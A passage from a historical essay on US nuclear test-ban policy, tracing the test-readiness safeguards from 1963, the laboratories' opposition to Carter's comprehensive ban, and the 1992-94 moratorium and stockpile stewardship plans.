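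If Walske was right, General Lemnitzer was too pessimistic in 1961 about what underground tests could show. The Pentagon strongly opposed a comprehensive ban, so Walske had a reason to make underground tests look indispensable. But the missiles he named existed, and the Air Force had begun to deploy Minuteman III in 1970. His claim about missile defence is weaker because he spoke only of a possibility.

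The Pentagon's conduct also shows that underground tests left gaps. In 1962 the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude explosion called Starfish Prime disrupted street lights in Honolulu, more than 800 miles away, and no underground test could reproduce a pulse on that scale. France was still testing in the atmosphere over the Pacific, so the Pentagon secretly collected data on weapons effects there. According to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), a collection of declassified documents, the State Department objected in 1972 that this amounted to taking part in the French tests and might violate the treaty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, let the programme go ahead.

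Walske's evidence also supports the critics who had said in 1963 that the treaty would not slow the arms race. Both superpowers later built missiles with independently aimed warheads. Robert McNamara had pressed for them to counter Soviet defences but, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, later regarded the decision as tragic.

The first eleven underground tests of the series that began in September 1961 all released significant radioactivity. Crews became better at containing the explosions, but on 18 December 1970 a test called Baneberry opened a crack 315 feet long and sent a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet into the air. It exposed 86 workers to radiation, and Canadian authorities detected particles on their side of the border. The United States stopped underground testing for six months while it worked on containment. The treaty forbade explosions that spread debris beyond a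 country's borders, but Washington and Moscow had a tacit agreement not to publicise each other's leaks.

### What the Chiefs thought of the laboratories and the monitoring

Safeguard B, the promise of modern laboratories, is hard to separate from the test programme that kept the laboratories in work. The best measure of both is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's own ratings, which appear in their *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980). For July 1975 to September 1976, the Chiefs rated support for underground testing and for the laboratories "marginally adequate", and they asked for more laboratory funding. Two years later they raised the laboratories' rating to "adequate" but kept testing at "marginally adequate". These ratings are fairly favourable, given that the Chiefs had every reason to ask for more.

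They complained about how tests were approved as well as about money. In March 1977 they wrote that an aggressive testing programme would be impossible until the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, had a specific procedure for reviewing and approving tests.

Monitoring improved early. In 1964 and 1965 the United States and Britain negotiated a secret agreement to extend the network of detection stations to Britain and several other countries, including Pakistan, Australia and South Africa, using US Air Force equipment. In January 1965 the Air Force collected debris in the Far East that had leaked from a Soviet underground test. But the Chiefs' standards rose, and in 1979 they still did not expect monitoring to meet their requirements until the early 1980s.

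### Two months' notice

Staying ready to resume atmospheric tests was harder. Operation Dominic, the 1962 Pacific test series, had involved more than 19,000 people, 95 ships and 233 aircraft, and had cost over $250 million. The government would not keep a force that size on standby for tests that might never be ordered, so planners looked for a way to test with a smaller one.

Instruments on aircraft worked so well during the later part of the Dominic nuclear test series that the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress in 1964 that it no longer needed large ground stations such as those at Christmas Island and Eniwetok. In 1963 the Air Force and the laboratories had begun fitting out three NC-135 jets, a military version of the Boeing 707, as flying laboratories, one each for Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The Air Force also formed a special unit at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico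 to keep aircraft ready.

The fixed bases were in and around Hawaii. Crews assembled test devices and loaded bombers at Barbers Point on Oahu, and fired instrument rockets from Kauai. Johnston Atoll, about 800 miles to the south-west, had the launch pads for high-altitude shots. The joint task force that had run Dominic remained in existence, with 159 authorised military posts in June 1965.

Every year from 1964 to 1968, the task force rehearsed a full test series in the Pacific. B-52 bombers dropped dummy bombs containing equipment that simulated the radiation and magnetic effects of a nuclear explosion, and scientists in the NC-135s practised recording those effects. The 1967 exercise involved 971 people, 170 of them from Sandia, according to Sandia's exhibit *Genesis of the Readiness Program*.

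The programme met its target in 1965. From then on, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Nevada Operations Office Planning Directive for Off-Continent Activities* (1970), the country could drop test bombs from aircraft, and launch some missiles, within two months of an order. Roswell Gilpatric had promised the Senate a range of two to six months, so the government had kept this part of the bargain within about two years.

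### Eclipses instead of explosions

President Kennedy had doubted that scientists would stay keen on tests that might never happen, and the flight crews soon gave that doubt some support. Mulkin's *In Flight*, a history of the Los Alamos eclipse missions, calls the simulated tests "rather bland" and says the researchers asked the Atomic Energy Commission for permission to study cosmic rays, the upper atmosphere and solar eclipses. They argued that research flights could replace some of the exercises without harming readiness, and the commission agreed.

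The aircraft suited this work because they flew above the clouds and most of the water vapour that spoil observations from the ground, and could follow the moon's shadow, which typically lengthened the view of a total eclipse by half. Los Alamos scientists first observed an eclipse from their plane in May 1965, over the South Pacific. In November 1966 all three laboratories sent aircraft to an eclipse off Brazil, where the Los Alamos team had 160 seconds of totality. Livermore had begun preparing more than a year earlier, according to the laboratory's *Airborne pursuit of a total eclipse*, and its instruments included one for measuring the temperature of the corona, the sun's outer atmosphere.

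Some of the results were useful science. Measurements from four eclipses between 1965 and 1972 indicated that the average temperature of the sun's corona changes little over the eleven-year activity cycle. In 1967, observations from two aircraft, one flying from New Zealand and the other from Alaska, showed that the northern and southern auroras looked like mirror images, about two seconds apart.

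The flights also gave the crews practice at something close to what an atmospheric test would have required. They had one chance to bring a plane full of delicate instruments to an exact point at an exact second. However, they could not practise handling a live weapon or running a fleet, and by the end of the decade nobody was rehearsing the larger operation.

### From two months to fourteen

In October 1968 planners revised the programme to put less emphasis on dropping bombs from aircraft and more on high-altitude tests of warheads for missile defence. These were the tests that underground testing could replace least well. They were also the slowest and most expensive to prepare, because they needed special rockets and instruments.

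A year later the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission decided to spend less and accept a slower start. Officials told Congress they did so for technical reasons and because of budget pressure. The agencies ended the joint exercises, cut contractor support by about half, reduced flying and stopped stocking the rockets that collected samples from the cloud. Laboratories would develop new instruments only as prototypes and buy the rest after an order to test.

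The September 1970 directive describes what remained. The Air Force was taking over Johnston Atoll, where workers had moved the launchers from their pads into storage. In Honolulu, the Post Office and another agency had moved into most of the buildings at the programme's main support site, though the Atomic Energy Commission kept the right to reclaim them. The Commission had disposed of its construction machinery and most of its vehicles and communications equipment, and expected to need replacements if testing resumed. The Pentagon still planned to use a temporary task force to launch a Thor rocket from Johnston that month as a trial for later high-altitude work.

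The planners expected the new notice times to be five to six months for the first tests of new devices and 12 to 14 months for high-altitude tests of Spartan, a missile-defence interceptor. The Spartan figure was well outside the range Gilpatric had given the Senate.

Both figures were also close to those of 1961–62, when the country had no readiness programme and needed less than six months to prepare the first atmospheric tests and an estimated 12 to 18 months for a proper high-altitude series. The comparison is a little unfair to the planners of 1970, who still had the aircraft and some experienced people, and who wanted to avoid the failures of 1962. Still, the programme no longer saved most of the time it was meant to save.

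### "Basic capability"

The aircraft programme shrank sharply in 1974. According to Sandia's exhibit, it ended in 1975, after the Air Force withdrew its support and President Ford removed the word "promptly" from the safeguard. Medalia dates Ford's decision to January 1976, which would mean the programme ended before he changed the safeguard.

Ford's version called for "the maintenance of the basic capability to resume nuclear testing in the atmosphere" if national security required it. It omitted the word "promptly", the reference to facilities and resources, and the clause about a Soviet breach. Because "basic capability" did not specify how many months a government could take to resume testing, it would be hard to show that a government had failed to maintain it.

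The Chiefs seem to have accepted the change. In their report on the months around Ford's decision, they rated support for readiness "adequate", higher than they rated testing or the laboratories, and they gave readiness the same rating in 1979. They were presumably judging the programme against Ford's wording, since they can hardly have been applying the standards of 1963. The Energy and Defense departments were still dividing up duties under this safeguard in a September 1984 memorandum, so some planning continued.

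The safeguards next changed with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Ratification waited while Washington sought stronger verification. On 25 September 1990 the Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0 and attached a declaration listing the safeguards, which in 1963 had rested on letters from the administration. But the Senate also said that the safeguards should be "consistent with national interests and resources", which left plenty of room to spend less.

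The senators also changed the description of underground testing from "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" to "effective and continuing", and required it to stay within the limits of test treaties. They adopted Ford's version of the readiness safeguard and split the monitoring safeguard into one for detecting explosions and one for intelligence.

| | Standard for atmospheric readiness | Notice before first tests |
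|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Facilities and resources to resume tests "promptly" | About two to six months promised |
| 1965 | Same | Two months achieved for airdrops and some missile launches |
| 1970 | Same | Five to six months planned, 12 to 14 for high-altitude Spartan tests |
| 1976 | "Basic capability" | None stated |
| 1990 | Same, now in a Senate declaration | None stated |
| 1993 | Congress bars spending on it | – |

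In 1993 Congress barred the government from spending money on keeping the ability to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The members who negotiated the final text wrote that the country "no longer needs to maintain the capability". Underground testing had already stopped under a moratorium that Congress passed in 1992, so two of the four original safeguards lapsed within about a year of each other.

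### Why readiness faded and testing did not

Medalia gives three reasons for Ford's decision: underground tests had made atmospheric ones less important, staying ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly was expensive, and resuming them would probably have been unpopular. Cost best explains the timing of the first cuts, since officials cited budget pressure in 1969. But a government that expected to need atmospheric tests would probably have found the money, as Kennedy did for Dominic.

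Fallout had made such an order much harder to give. The leak from a single underground test, Baneberry, was front-page news and stopped testing for half a year. In 1976, the year of Ford's decision, the United States protested to China about an atmospheric test, and a Chinese diplomat replied that Washington "had no credentials" to complain because it had carried out such tests itself. An American test series in the Pacific would have destroyed whatever credibility these protests had.

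The programme's main remaining technical purpose also weakened. After 1968 the programme had concentrated on missile defence, but in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such defences to a few sites, and the United States shut its only site in 1976. Far fewer people then needed data that only a high-altitude explosion could provide.

It is hard to know whether readiness ever discouraged the Soviet Union from breaking the treaty. The Soviet Union did not resume atmospheric testing while the United States could respond in two months, or after 1969, when the United States would have needed much longer. It had a large underground programme of its own, and a breach would have hurt it politically. Quick readiness was therefore probably unnecessary by the 1970s. The Chiefs could not have known that in 1963, two years after the Soviet Union had surprised them, and it was reasonable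 to let readiness decline as the danger receded.

The Chiefs had most of their influence before the Senate voted, and afterwards they could only complain, which is less reassuring for anyone who accepts a treaty in return for such a promise. Atmospheric readiness lost its money and equipment first, while researchers were still flying. Few people depended on it for their daily work, and the Air Force was glad to be rid of it. Underground testing had the support of two design laboratories, the armed services and a series of missile programmes.

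Neglecting atmospheric readiness was also less risky because the government was still testing underground in Nevada. Those tests kept its designers and test crews in practice, and they would have brought much of what they knew to a new Pacific series. A comprehensive ban would end that testing, so a promise to stay ready to resume would matter far more and be much harder to keep.

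## The comprehensive ban that the laboratories opposed, 1977–1987

President Carter wanted to end all nuclear tests, including the underground ones that had kept the weapons laboratories busy since 1963. *Comprehensive Contradiction* (Leonard, 2012) quotes his earlier call for a five-year halt to all nuclear explosions. As president he sought a treaty with no end date, and American, British and Soviet negotiators opened talks in Geneva in the summer of 1977. That November the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered a three-year ban on weapons tests. American negotiators persuaded Moscow to make it indefinite, according to *The Test Ban Challenge*, Burr's (2010) commentary on declassified documents. Within a year the United States itself retreated to three years, after its laboratories, the Joint Chiefs and the Energy Department objected to anything longer.

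### What could go wrong with an untested warhead

Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, and Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, made their case against a comprehensive ban in letters to Representative Jack Kemp in April 1977 and in testimony that September. The letters and testimony appear in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties* (1977).

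They first argued that warheads deteriorate with age. Plutonium has a half-life of 24,000 years, but Batzel explained that the materials in a warhead are chemically reactive and corrode when confined together. He said that a major fraction of the warheads might not work after about 20 years. Agnew compared a warhead to a new car left on jacks for 20 years, which would need new tyres before anyone could drive it.

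Batzel accepted that rebuilding each warhead exactly as before would work in theory, but said that in practice something always changed. A material might no longer be available, safety rules might be stricter, or someone might want to save money. Agnew added that health and safety regulations now ruled out some of the original materials. The laboratories already approved minor changes without a nuclear test, but the people who approved them were constantly working on tests of similar devices. Batzel thought that without this experience nobody would have a basis for confidence.

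Both directors expected the experience to disappear within a few years of a ban. Batzel thought the most skilled people, especially the young ones, would leave, and that those who stayed would eventually become "unable to recognize that they are becoming incompetent". This argument is hard to answer because any reassurance from the remaining staff would be suspect.

The directors particularly valued small tests. Agnew wrote that tests of five kilotons and below had been very important for weapon safety and for repairing faults in the stockpile. A test of that size can show whether a large warhead's primary starts properly, though not the warhead's full power. Agnew was also certain that the Soviet Union could conduct such tests undetected. He feared that Soviet designers would stay in practice by cheating on a complete ban, while the Americans obeyed it and lost their skills.

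Agnew made one large concession when he told Kemp that "with ample money, no restrictions on materials, and adequate non-nuclear testing", the country could maintain its stockpile as it was for at least ten years. But he thought the ability to design new weapons would last only a few years.

Neither director argued that a ban would close his laboratory. Agnew told the senators that weapons made up less than half of the work at Los Alamos, and that between a fifth and a third of the weapons work was directly connected with tests, so testing accounted for at most about a sixth of the laboratory's work. He added that the laboratory might still need all the people who did that work, to inspect ageing warheads more closely. Batzel estimated that keeping the stockpile reliable without tests would take 60 to 80 per cent of Livermore's existing effort.

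Agnew wanted Soviet arms cuts, rather than money for the laboratories, in return for limits on testing. He said he would support no further limits until the Soviet Union had agreed to meaningful cuts in missiles and bombers and in its conventional forces in Europe. The Joint Chiefs had reasoned similarly in 1963, when they looked for political gains to offset the treaty's military disadvantages.

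### From an indefinite ban to three years

The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a comprehensive ban from March 1977. Their April 1978 list of what they needed tests for went well beyond the upkeep of existing warheads. It included correcting faults in those warheads and replacing old ones, but also fitting existing designs to new missiles, adding new safety and control systems, and checking that weapons would survive nearby nuclear explosions.

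That month the British prime minister, James Callaghan, telephoned Carter. Experts in both countries were now saying they would need a few controlled explosions while the treaty was in force, and Callaghan said he would need a lot of convincing. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the call, Carter replied that such tests would "short-circuit the basic thrust of the treaty" and that nobody had yet raised the question with him.

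On 2 May his advisers met in the White House Situation Room to discuss a British proposal for a treaty of fixed length. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee* meeting records a dispute over how large an experiment the treaty should allow. The Chiefs and the Energy Department said that three to five kilotons would be enough to solve reliability problems. Everyone agreed that even experiments of a few pounds or tons would help with stockpile problems and "would be useful for maintaining the laboratories", which the officials treated as a purpose in its own right.

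They also argued about what should happen when the treaty expired. Defense Secretary Harold Brown, a former Livermore director who had testified for the 1963 treaty, preferred a declared plan to resume testing over a mere option to do so. He said a plan would make it easier to keep laboratory staff, please Congress, and oblige supporters of the ban to justify extending it. The State Department and the arms control agency worried that announcing such a plan would weaken the treaty's main benefit, which was to discourage other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

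General David Jones, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, was the only participant who would not support a treaty of fixed length. He cited the laboratory directors, who had said they could not maintain adequate confidence in the stockpile without testing. Jones acknowledged that the directors had been speaking of an indefinite treaty, and the participants agreed to ask them about a shorter one.

Carter soon changed the American position to a five-year treaty in a presidential directive, which the catalogue entry for Brzezinski (1978), *Comprehensive Test Ban*, dates to 20 May. Burr reports that the directors, the Chiefs and Energy Secretary James Schlesinger complained that they had been left out of this decision. The complaint is only partly convincing, since the Chiefs and Schlesinger's department had discussed a five-year treaty at the meeting on 2 May. The directors had a better case, because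 they had not attended.

At the next meeting, on 12 June, the president's deputy national security adviser, David Aaron, pointed out that Carter had already ruled out kiloton-sized tests. According to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*, Schlesinger then argued instead that, without such tests, the laboratories' ability to keep their skills would depend on whether the ban lasted three years or five.

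Schlesinger won this argument within weeks. Brzezinski set out new instructions in *Draft Presidential Directive/NSC*, an undated text from mid-1978, and Carter wrote "ok" on them.

| | Length | Experiments allowed | When the treaty expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1977 | Indefinite | Not settled | – |
| 20 May 1978 | Five years | None of kiloton size | Tests for safety and reliability, unless shown to be unnecessary |
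| Mid-1978 | Three years | Under 100 pounds | Declared intention to resume, unless safeguards and studies show no need |

The 100-pound limit was tens of thousands of times smaller than the tests the Chiefs wanted, but it would have allowed hydronuclear experiments like those Los Alamos carried out during the 1958–1961 pause. Officials had a similar dispute in the 1990s over the size of permitted experiments.

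These concessions did not win over the Chiefs. In June they said that a three-year treaty would carry less risk than a five-year one, and that a safeguards programme with an assured return to testing could partly offset the risk. In September they raised a new objection to the terms that made the ban easier for the laboratories to bear, questioning whether such a short treaty, with an announced option to resume testing, would do much to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

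### Agnew and Batzel meet the president

In 1978 Schlesinger arranged for the two directors to see Carter. Agnew described the meeting in *The View from San Diego*, an interview he gave Mulkin in the early 1980s, after he had left Los Alamos to run a reactor company. He said he and Batzel spent almost two hours with the president and "influenced Carter with facts so that he did not introduce the CTB". He had no doubt that they had changed Carter's mind, because they had made so many enemies on the other side.

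In an oral history interview, Schlesinger (1984) confirmed part of this, saying that he and others had "brought in the head of the labs to express some concerns to the President". But he attributed the delay mostly to a separate conversation with Hamilton Jordan, Carter's political adviser. Schlesinger told Jordan that Congress disliked the test ban and that pushing it through would wreck Carter's chances of ratifying SALT II, the treaty then under negotiation to limit long-range missiles and bombers. By Schlesinger's account, Jordan decided on the spot to defer the test ban until after SALT.

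Both men were describing their own success, and Schlesinger's memory was not perfect. He said that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, took office as a vigorous supporter of the ban and that "we had turned Brzezinski around". But according to Burr, Brzezinski had thought the ban a "nonstarter" early in Carter's presidency.

No minutes of the directors' meeting are available, and Burr notes that records of the wider change from five years to three are also missing. Between the directive of 20 May and the new instructions of mid-1978, Carter shortened the treaty and accepted very small experiments, as the directors' allies wanted. The meeting may well have contributed to these changes, which is a more modest claim than Agnew's but fits the dates.

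The documents contradict the claim that Carter gave up the ban. Burr reports that in September 1978 Carter told Brzezinski he still leaned towards a three-year ban and wanted to complete it at the same time as SALT II. A footnote to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the June 1979 summit shows that, shortly before signing SALT II, Carter handed Brezhnev a note saying that the two countries must conclude a comprehensive ban "with or without Britain". Agnew helped to weaken the treaty but did not persuade Carter to abandon it.

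### What Carter offered the laboratories

In written answers to the Senate in 1977, administration officials said that under a ban they would move everyone who worked on tests into other weapons research for at least the first three to five years. Alfred Starbird, who oversaw weapons work at the Energy Department and had run the military side of the Atomic Energy Commission during the first pause, sent further details. The laboratories would expand related work such as laser fusion, theoretical calculations and tests of non-nuclear components, and the factories would keep up their skills by continuously replacing a small number of warheads. His department expected confidence in the stockpile to stay high for up to five years but decline significantly after 10 or 20.

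In 1978 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance suggested a "vigorous Safeguards program" of computer simulation and better quality control as an alternative to larger experiments. Carter ordered his advisers to draw up a safeguards plan by 31 July. The State Department's historians could not find such a plan, so it is unclear whether anyone finished it.

None of these proposals came with a budget, and Carter made no public promise like the one in Kennedy's 1963 letter. The laboratories also had a growing programme to protect. Operating spending on weapons research and testing rose from $404 million in 1974 to a requested $581 million in 1978, though inflation accounted for much of the increase.

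Kennedy made his promises when he needed the Senate's votes. Carter never had a finished treaty to submit, so the laboratories were not refusing a generous offer. Money might have resolved much of the technical objection to a short ban, since three years fell well within Agnew's estimate of ten and the Energy Department's estimate of five. It would have done less to ease fears of Soviet cheating or the suspicion that a three-year ban would become permanent. Unlike Kennedy, Carter could not offer the laboratories continued underground testing.

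### SALT, verification, Britain and Afghanistan

Disagreement over verification had blocked earlier attempts at a comprehensive ban, but by 1978 it was no longer the main dispute between Washington and Moscow. The Soviet Union had refused for years to allow monitoring inside its borders. During Carter's presidency, it accepted unmanned seismic stations in principle, as *Low Threshold Test Ban* (1987) recounts. In September 1978, Vance and Paul Warnke, the head of the arms control agency, reported that the Soviets were also moving towards American positions on inspections and peaceful nuclear explosions. The Joint Chiefs still thought the proposed network of stations would leave a comprehensive ban "essentially unverifiable", but they had acknowledged in June that their colleagues had overruled them.

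SALT II explains more of the delay. In September 1978 Brown and Schlesinger both warned Carter that the test ban could endanger SALT II in the Senate, and Brzezinski wanted to see whether the Soviets would let the test ban talks drag on. The laboratories also figured in this concern, because Schlesinger expected criticism from the Chiefs and the laboratory directors to fuel the opposition in Congress. Kincade's *Banning nuclear tests* likewise links the administration's hesitation to doubts about ratification, vigorous lobbying and a shift in the debate from verification to reliability.

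In Britain, Callaghan resisted test explosions during the treaty, but his foreign secretary, David Owen, favoured a five-year limit because he worried about maintaining British warheads. Carter's phrase "with or without Britain" suggests that British reluctance had become a separate problem by mid-1979.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended any realistic chance of ratification. Herbert York, another former director of Livermore, who was then negotiating the test ban for Carter, later said that after the invasion "all was lost". The talks continued for a time. The State Department's *Comprehensive Test Ban; Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, a list of declassified papers, includes a July 1980 White House committee meeting on the ban.

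The laboratories' opposition best explains why the proposed treaty's duration became so short. It was probably not enough to defeat the ban alone, since Carter still wanted one after hearing the directors' objections. But it delayed the negotiations in 1978 and made the ban look like a threat to SALT II, and the delay lasted until the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made both treaties hopeless.

### Kidder's answer from inside Livermore

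Congress again considered limits on nuclear testing in the 1980s. In April 1987, Owens (1987) noted in *U.S. Nuclear Testing* that a pending bill would cut off money for tests above one kiloton. In *A Low-Threshold Test Ban Is Feasible*, published in *Science*, Feiveson, Paine and von Hippel (1987) proposed a similar limit. Their plan would let the laboratories test freely below one kiloton at a special site and conduct an average of one test a year of up to 15 kilotons to check the stockpile's reliability.

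This exception was larger than the three to five kilotons that the Chiefs and the Energy Department had called adequate in 1978, although it allowed only about one such test a year. George Miller and Paul Brown, two managers at Livermore, and their co-author Nordyke still opposed it in the same journal. They wanted to keep the existing 150-kiloton limit and argued that new test bans would distract from negotiated cuts in nuclear and conventional weapons. Ten years earlier, Agnew had also put arms cuts first.

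Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, disagreed with the laboratory's managers about the need for tests. His *Maintaining the US Stockpile of Nuclear Weapons*, dated October 1987, reviewed the results of several classes of past tests. It also examined the problems with 14 warhead designs since 1958 that opponents of a ban often cited as proof that the stockpile could not stay reliable without testing. Kidder concluded that high confidence in the existing warheads was justified, and that they were robust enough for the country to trust remanufactured copies without exploding one.

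This conclusion challenged Batzel's argument about rebuilding. Both men could accept that a rebuilt warhead would differ slightly from the original, but Kidder thought the designs could tolerate such differences. His finding covered existing designs and rebuilt copies of them, so it did not address Agnew's concern about the ability to design new weapons.

Miller and Brown wrote the laboratory's official reply with Carol Alonso, another Livermore manager. Their October 1987 report to Congress covered stockpile reliability, remanufacture and the role of testing. *Senate Hearing 105-267* reprinted it ten years later, when senators were again questioning the laboratories about a comprehensive ban.

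In a follow-up paper, *Maintaining the US Stockpile of Nuclear Weapons During a Test Ban*, Kidder recommended that the government prepare to maintain the stockpile without nuclear tests and set aside money to do so. Agnew had made "ample money" a condition of his ten-year estimate, so Kidder, Livermore's leading dissenter, and Agnew, one of the ban's strongest opponents, agreed at least that maintaining the warheads without tests would need generous funding.

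Congress later adopted much the same idea. After Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev reaffirmed in May 1988 that they would negotiate on testing, Congress ordered the energy secretary to set up a programme to keep existing warhead designs safe and reliable in case a low-threshold or comprehensive ban took effect. The requirement, codified in the U.S. Code as *Nuclear test ban readiness program*, came before there was any such treaty to bargain over.

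## Stockpile stewardship and the zero-yield decision, 1992–1996

In 1988 Congress had only asked the Energy Department to prepare for a test ban, but in 1992 it stopped the tests itself. Mikhail Gorbachev had announced a one-year Soviet moratorium in October 1991, Boris Yeltsin kept to it after the Soviet Union broke up, and France suspended its tests in April 1992. On 3 August 1992 the Senate voted 68 to 26 for an amendment by Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1992 Scorecard Vote* (1992). Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, had visited Hiroshima as a naval officer a month after the bombing. President Bush very reluctantly signed the amendment, which was part of a spending bill that also funded the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator.

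The law halted American tests for nine months, then allowed up to 15 more before 30 September 1996. A safety test had to involve adding a specific safety feature to an existing warhead. For a reliability test, the president had to certify to Congress that the test was vital to national security. Britain, which had no test site of its own, could use up to three of the 15. *Preserving the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Under a Comprehensive Test Ban* (Mosher 1997), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, gives a total of 18, perhaps by counting the British tests separately. The law banned all testing after 30 September 1996 unless a foreign state tested after that date (text reproduced by CustomsMobile).

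Kennedy in 1963 and Carter in 1978 had wanted the laboratories' support, or at least their silence, before limiting testing. In 1993 the laboratories' tests were already due to end by a set date, whether or not the laboratories agreed.

### Fifteen tests and a sceptical secretary

Bill Clinton had promised a comprehensive test ban during his campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Adds 15 Months to Ban on Nuclear Tests*. In February 1993 his national security adviser, Anthony Lake, ordered a review of testing policy, according to the Clinton Library's guide to its records, *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban*. That spring the new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, was asked to approve all 15 tests: six for Los Alamos, six for Livermore and three for Britain. O'Leary was a lawyer and former power company executive with no background in nuclear weapons. She astonished her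 staff by saying she needed to learn more before she signed.

The physicist Frank von Hippel described the meeting that followed, which he attended as an outside adviser, in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019). George Miller of Livermore and John Immele of Los Alamos presented the tests, and the directors of all three laboratories also attended. The other outside advisers were the Stanford physicist Sidney Drell; James Schlesinger, who had opposed Carter's test ban as energy secretary; and Ray Kidder, the Livermore dissenter whose 1987 report Miller had helped to rebut.

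Miller later recalled that some of the tests would have helped to fit the Navy's missile warheads with a chemical explosive much less likely to go off in an accident. Others would have checked one weapon of each type in the stockpile, tried out designs with more room for error, filled gaps in basic physics or explored devices that other countries might build. Kidder and von Hippel doubted that these tests met the law's conditions. The Navy had already refused the new explosive, which could make its warheads larger and heavier, and the laboratories did not seem to have specific doubts about the reliability of any existing weapon.

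Drell and Schlesinger made political arguments for testing. Schlesinger wanted Britain to be able to test and thought the United States might as well test too. In Nevada, crews had already drilled a 1,600-foot hole for a British warhead. Drell believed the government had to carry out the tests to win the laboratory directors' support when a treaty reached the Senate, so he was in effect proposing to compensate the laboratories with tests.

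Al Narath, the director of Sandia, suggested money instead. Von Hippel recalls that Narath told O'Leary, "in effect", that the laboratories could agree with her if she gave them "as much funding for not testing" as they had been getting for testing.

This is the most direct evidence of a bargain, but it comes only from von Hippel, who paraphrased the remark 26 years later. He opposed testing and later criticised the programme that came out of the meeting. He does not say how the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore responded. Narath had the least to lose from a test ban, since Sandia could test most of the warhead parts it was responsible for without a nuclear explosion.

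O'Leary still had to persuade the rest of the administration. Von Hippel heard that the defense secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs all opposed her, and that Clinton took her side. *US abandons plans to test weapons* (Down To Earth, 1993) reported that the administration also dropped a plan for nine tests because of opposition in Congress.

On 3 July 1993 Clinton extended the moratorium to at least September 1994. He conceded more tests could bring some improvements in safety and reliability, but thought they would do more harm by encouraging other countries to test. Clinton (1993) promised to explore "other means of maintaining our confidence" in the weapons, and said he would prepare to test again if another country broke the moratorium. China tested on 5 October. The White House responded by listing what it would consider in deciding whether to resume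 testing (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1993), but the United States never resumed.

### A project for each laboratory

Victor Reis, a Pentagon research official who had attended O'Leary's meeting, moved to the Energy Department to run its weapons programme. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) describes how he worked out the "other means" with six managers, two from each laboratory. They included Miller and Immele, who had asked O'Leary for the tests. Congress gave the effort a legal basis in the defence act for 1994, which called for preserving the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons.

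The planners expected the country to keep between 1,500 and 5,000 weapons after 20 years, of much the same types. These weapons would grow older than any before them, while the people who had designed and tested them retired. Confidence in the weapons depended on those people, so the laboratories had to build new tools and try them out while the veterans could still judge the results. Siegfried Hecker, then the director of Los Alamos, explained this strategy in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Siegfried Hecker's Interview*.

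The team recommended a major new project for each laboratory:

- Los Alamos would get the Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test facility. It takes X-ray pictures, from two directions, of a mock warhead core as chemical explosives crush it. The core contains a substitute for plutonium that cannot explode.
- Livermore would get the National Ignition Facility, in which 192 laser beams compress a tiny pellet of hydrogen fuel until its atoms fuse. This reproduces some of the conditions inside a warhead's thermonuclear secondary.
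- Sandia would get a complex for designing and making very small electronic and mechanical parts.

Each project was a large extension of work the laboratory was already doing. Construction of the Los Alamos facility had begun in 1989, well before the moratorium, so the test ban cannot explain all of it.

The laboratories would also get much faster computers. Their existing programs mostly treated a warhead as perfectly symmetrical, which had been good enough when a test could settle any doubt. Cracks and corrosion are not symmetrical, so designers wanted to simulate weapons in three dimensions. Planners estimated that within ten years they would need computers 10,000 times faster than the best of 1993.

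Crews would carry out subcritical experiments in Nevada, using explosives to compress amounts of plutonium too small to sustain a chain reaction. These experiments would show how plutonium behaves as it ages and keep a test crew in practice. By 1997 the official goal was to be able to resume underground testing within three years of an order, a much longer lead time than was promised for atmospheric tests in 1963.

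Reis and his team estimated that the whole strategy would cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years. They said this was about what the testing programme had cost, and that there would be no "peace dividend". They were presumably comparing it with the cost of the whole weapons programme, since the explosions were only part of that programme.

Von Hippel joined the White House science office in September 1993. He found that Robert Bell, of the National Security Council staff, was requiring the budget office to provide at least $3.6 billion a year for the weapons programme and to give the laboratories great freedom in spending it. Von Hippel writes that each laboratory director specified investments that would be essential to his laboratory's support for a test ban.

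### Livermore and its laser

The National Ignition Facility was the most expensive and most disputed of these projects. Livermore needed it badly because the Energy Department was considering moving all nuclear design work to one laboratory, probably Los Alamos. In September 1994, the Los Angeles Times article *Livermore's Hope for Giant Laser Ignites Protests* reported that the laser could help save Livermore as a weapons laboratory, and that officials from Nevada and New Mexico were trying to get it for their own states.

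Two California congressmen withdrew their support that summer, and O'Leary told her staff to answer a long list of questions about the laser before she decided. Spurgeon Keeny, the president of the Arms Control Association, called it a "Rolls-Royce" approach. Mike Campbell, who ran the laser programme, said one of its purposes was to "keep smart people engaged in relevant physics".

In July 1994 the Congressional Budget Office warned that the planned funding was probably too small for everything the administration intended to do, according to AIP's summary, *CBO Paper Looks at DOE's Nuclear Weapons Labs*. The office's cheapest alternative would have cancelled the laser, ended testing work in Nevada and left a single design laboratory, saving $365 million a year from 1999.

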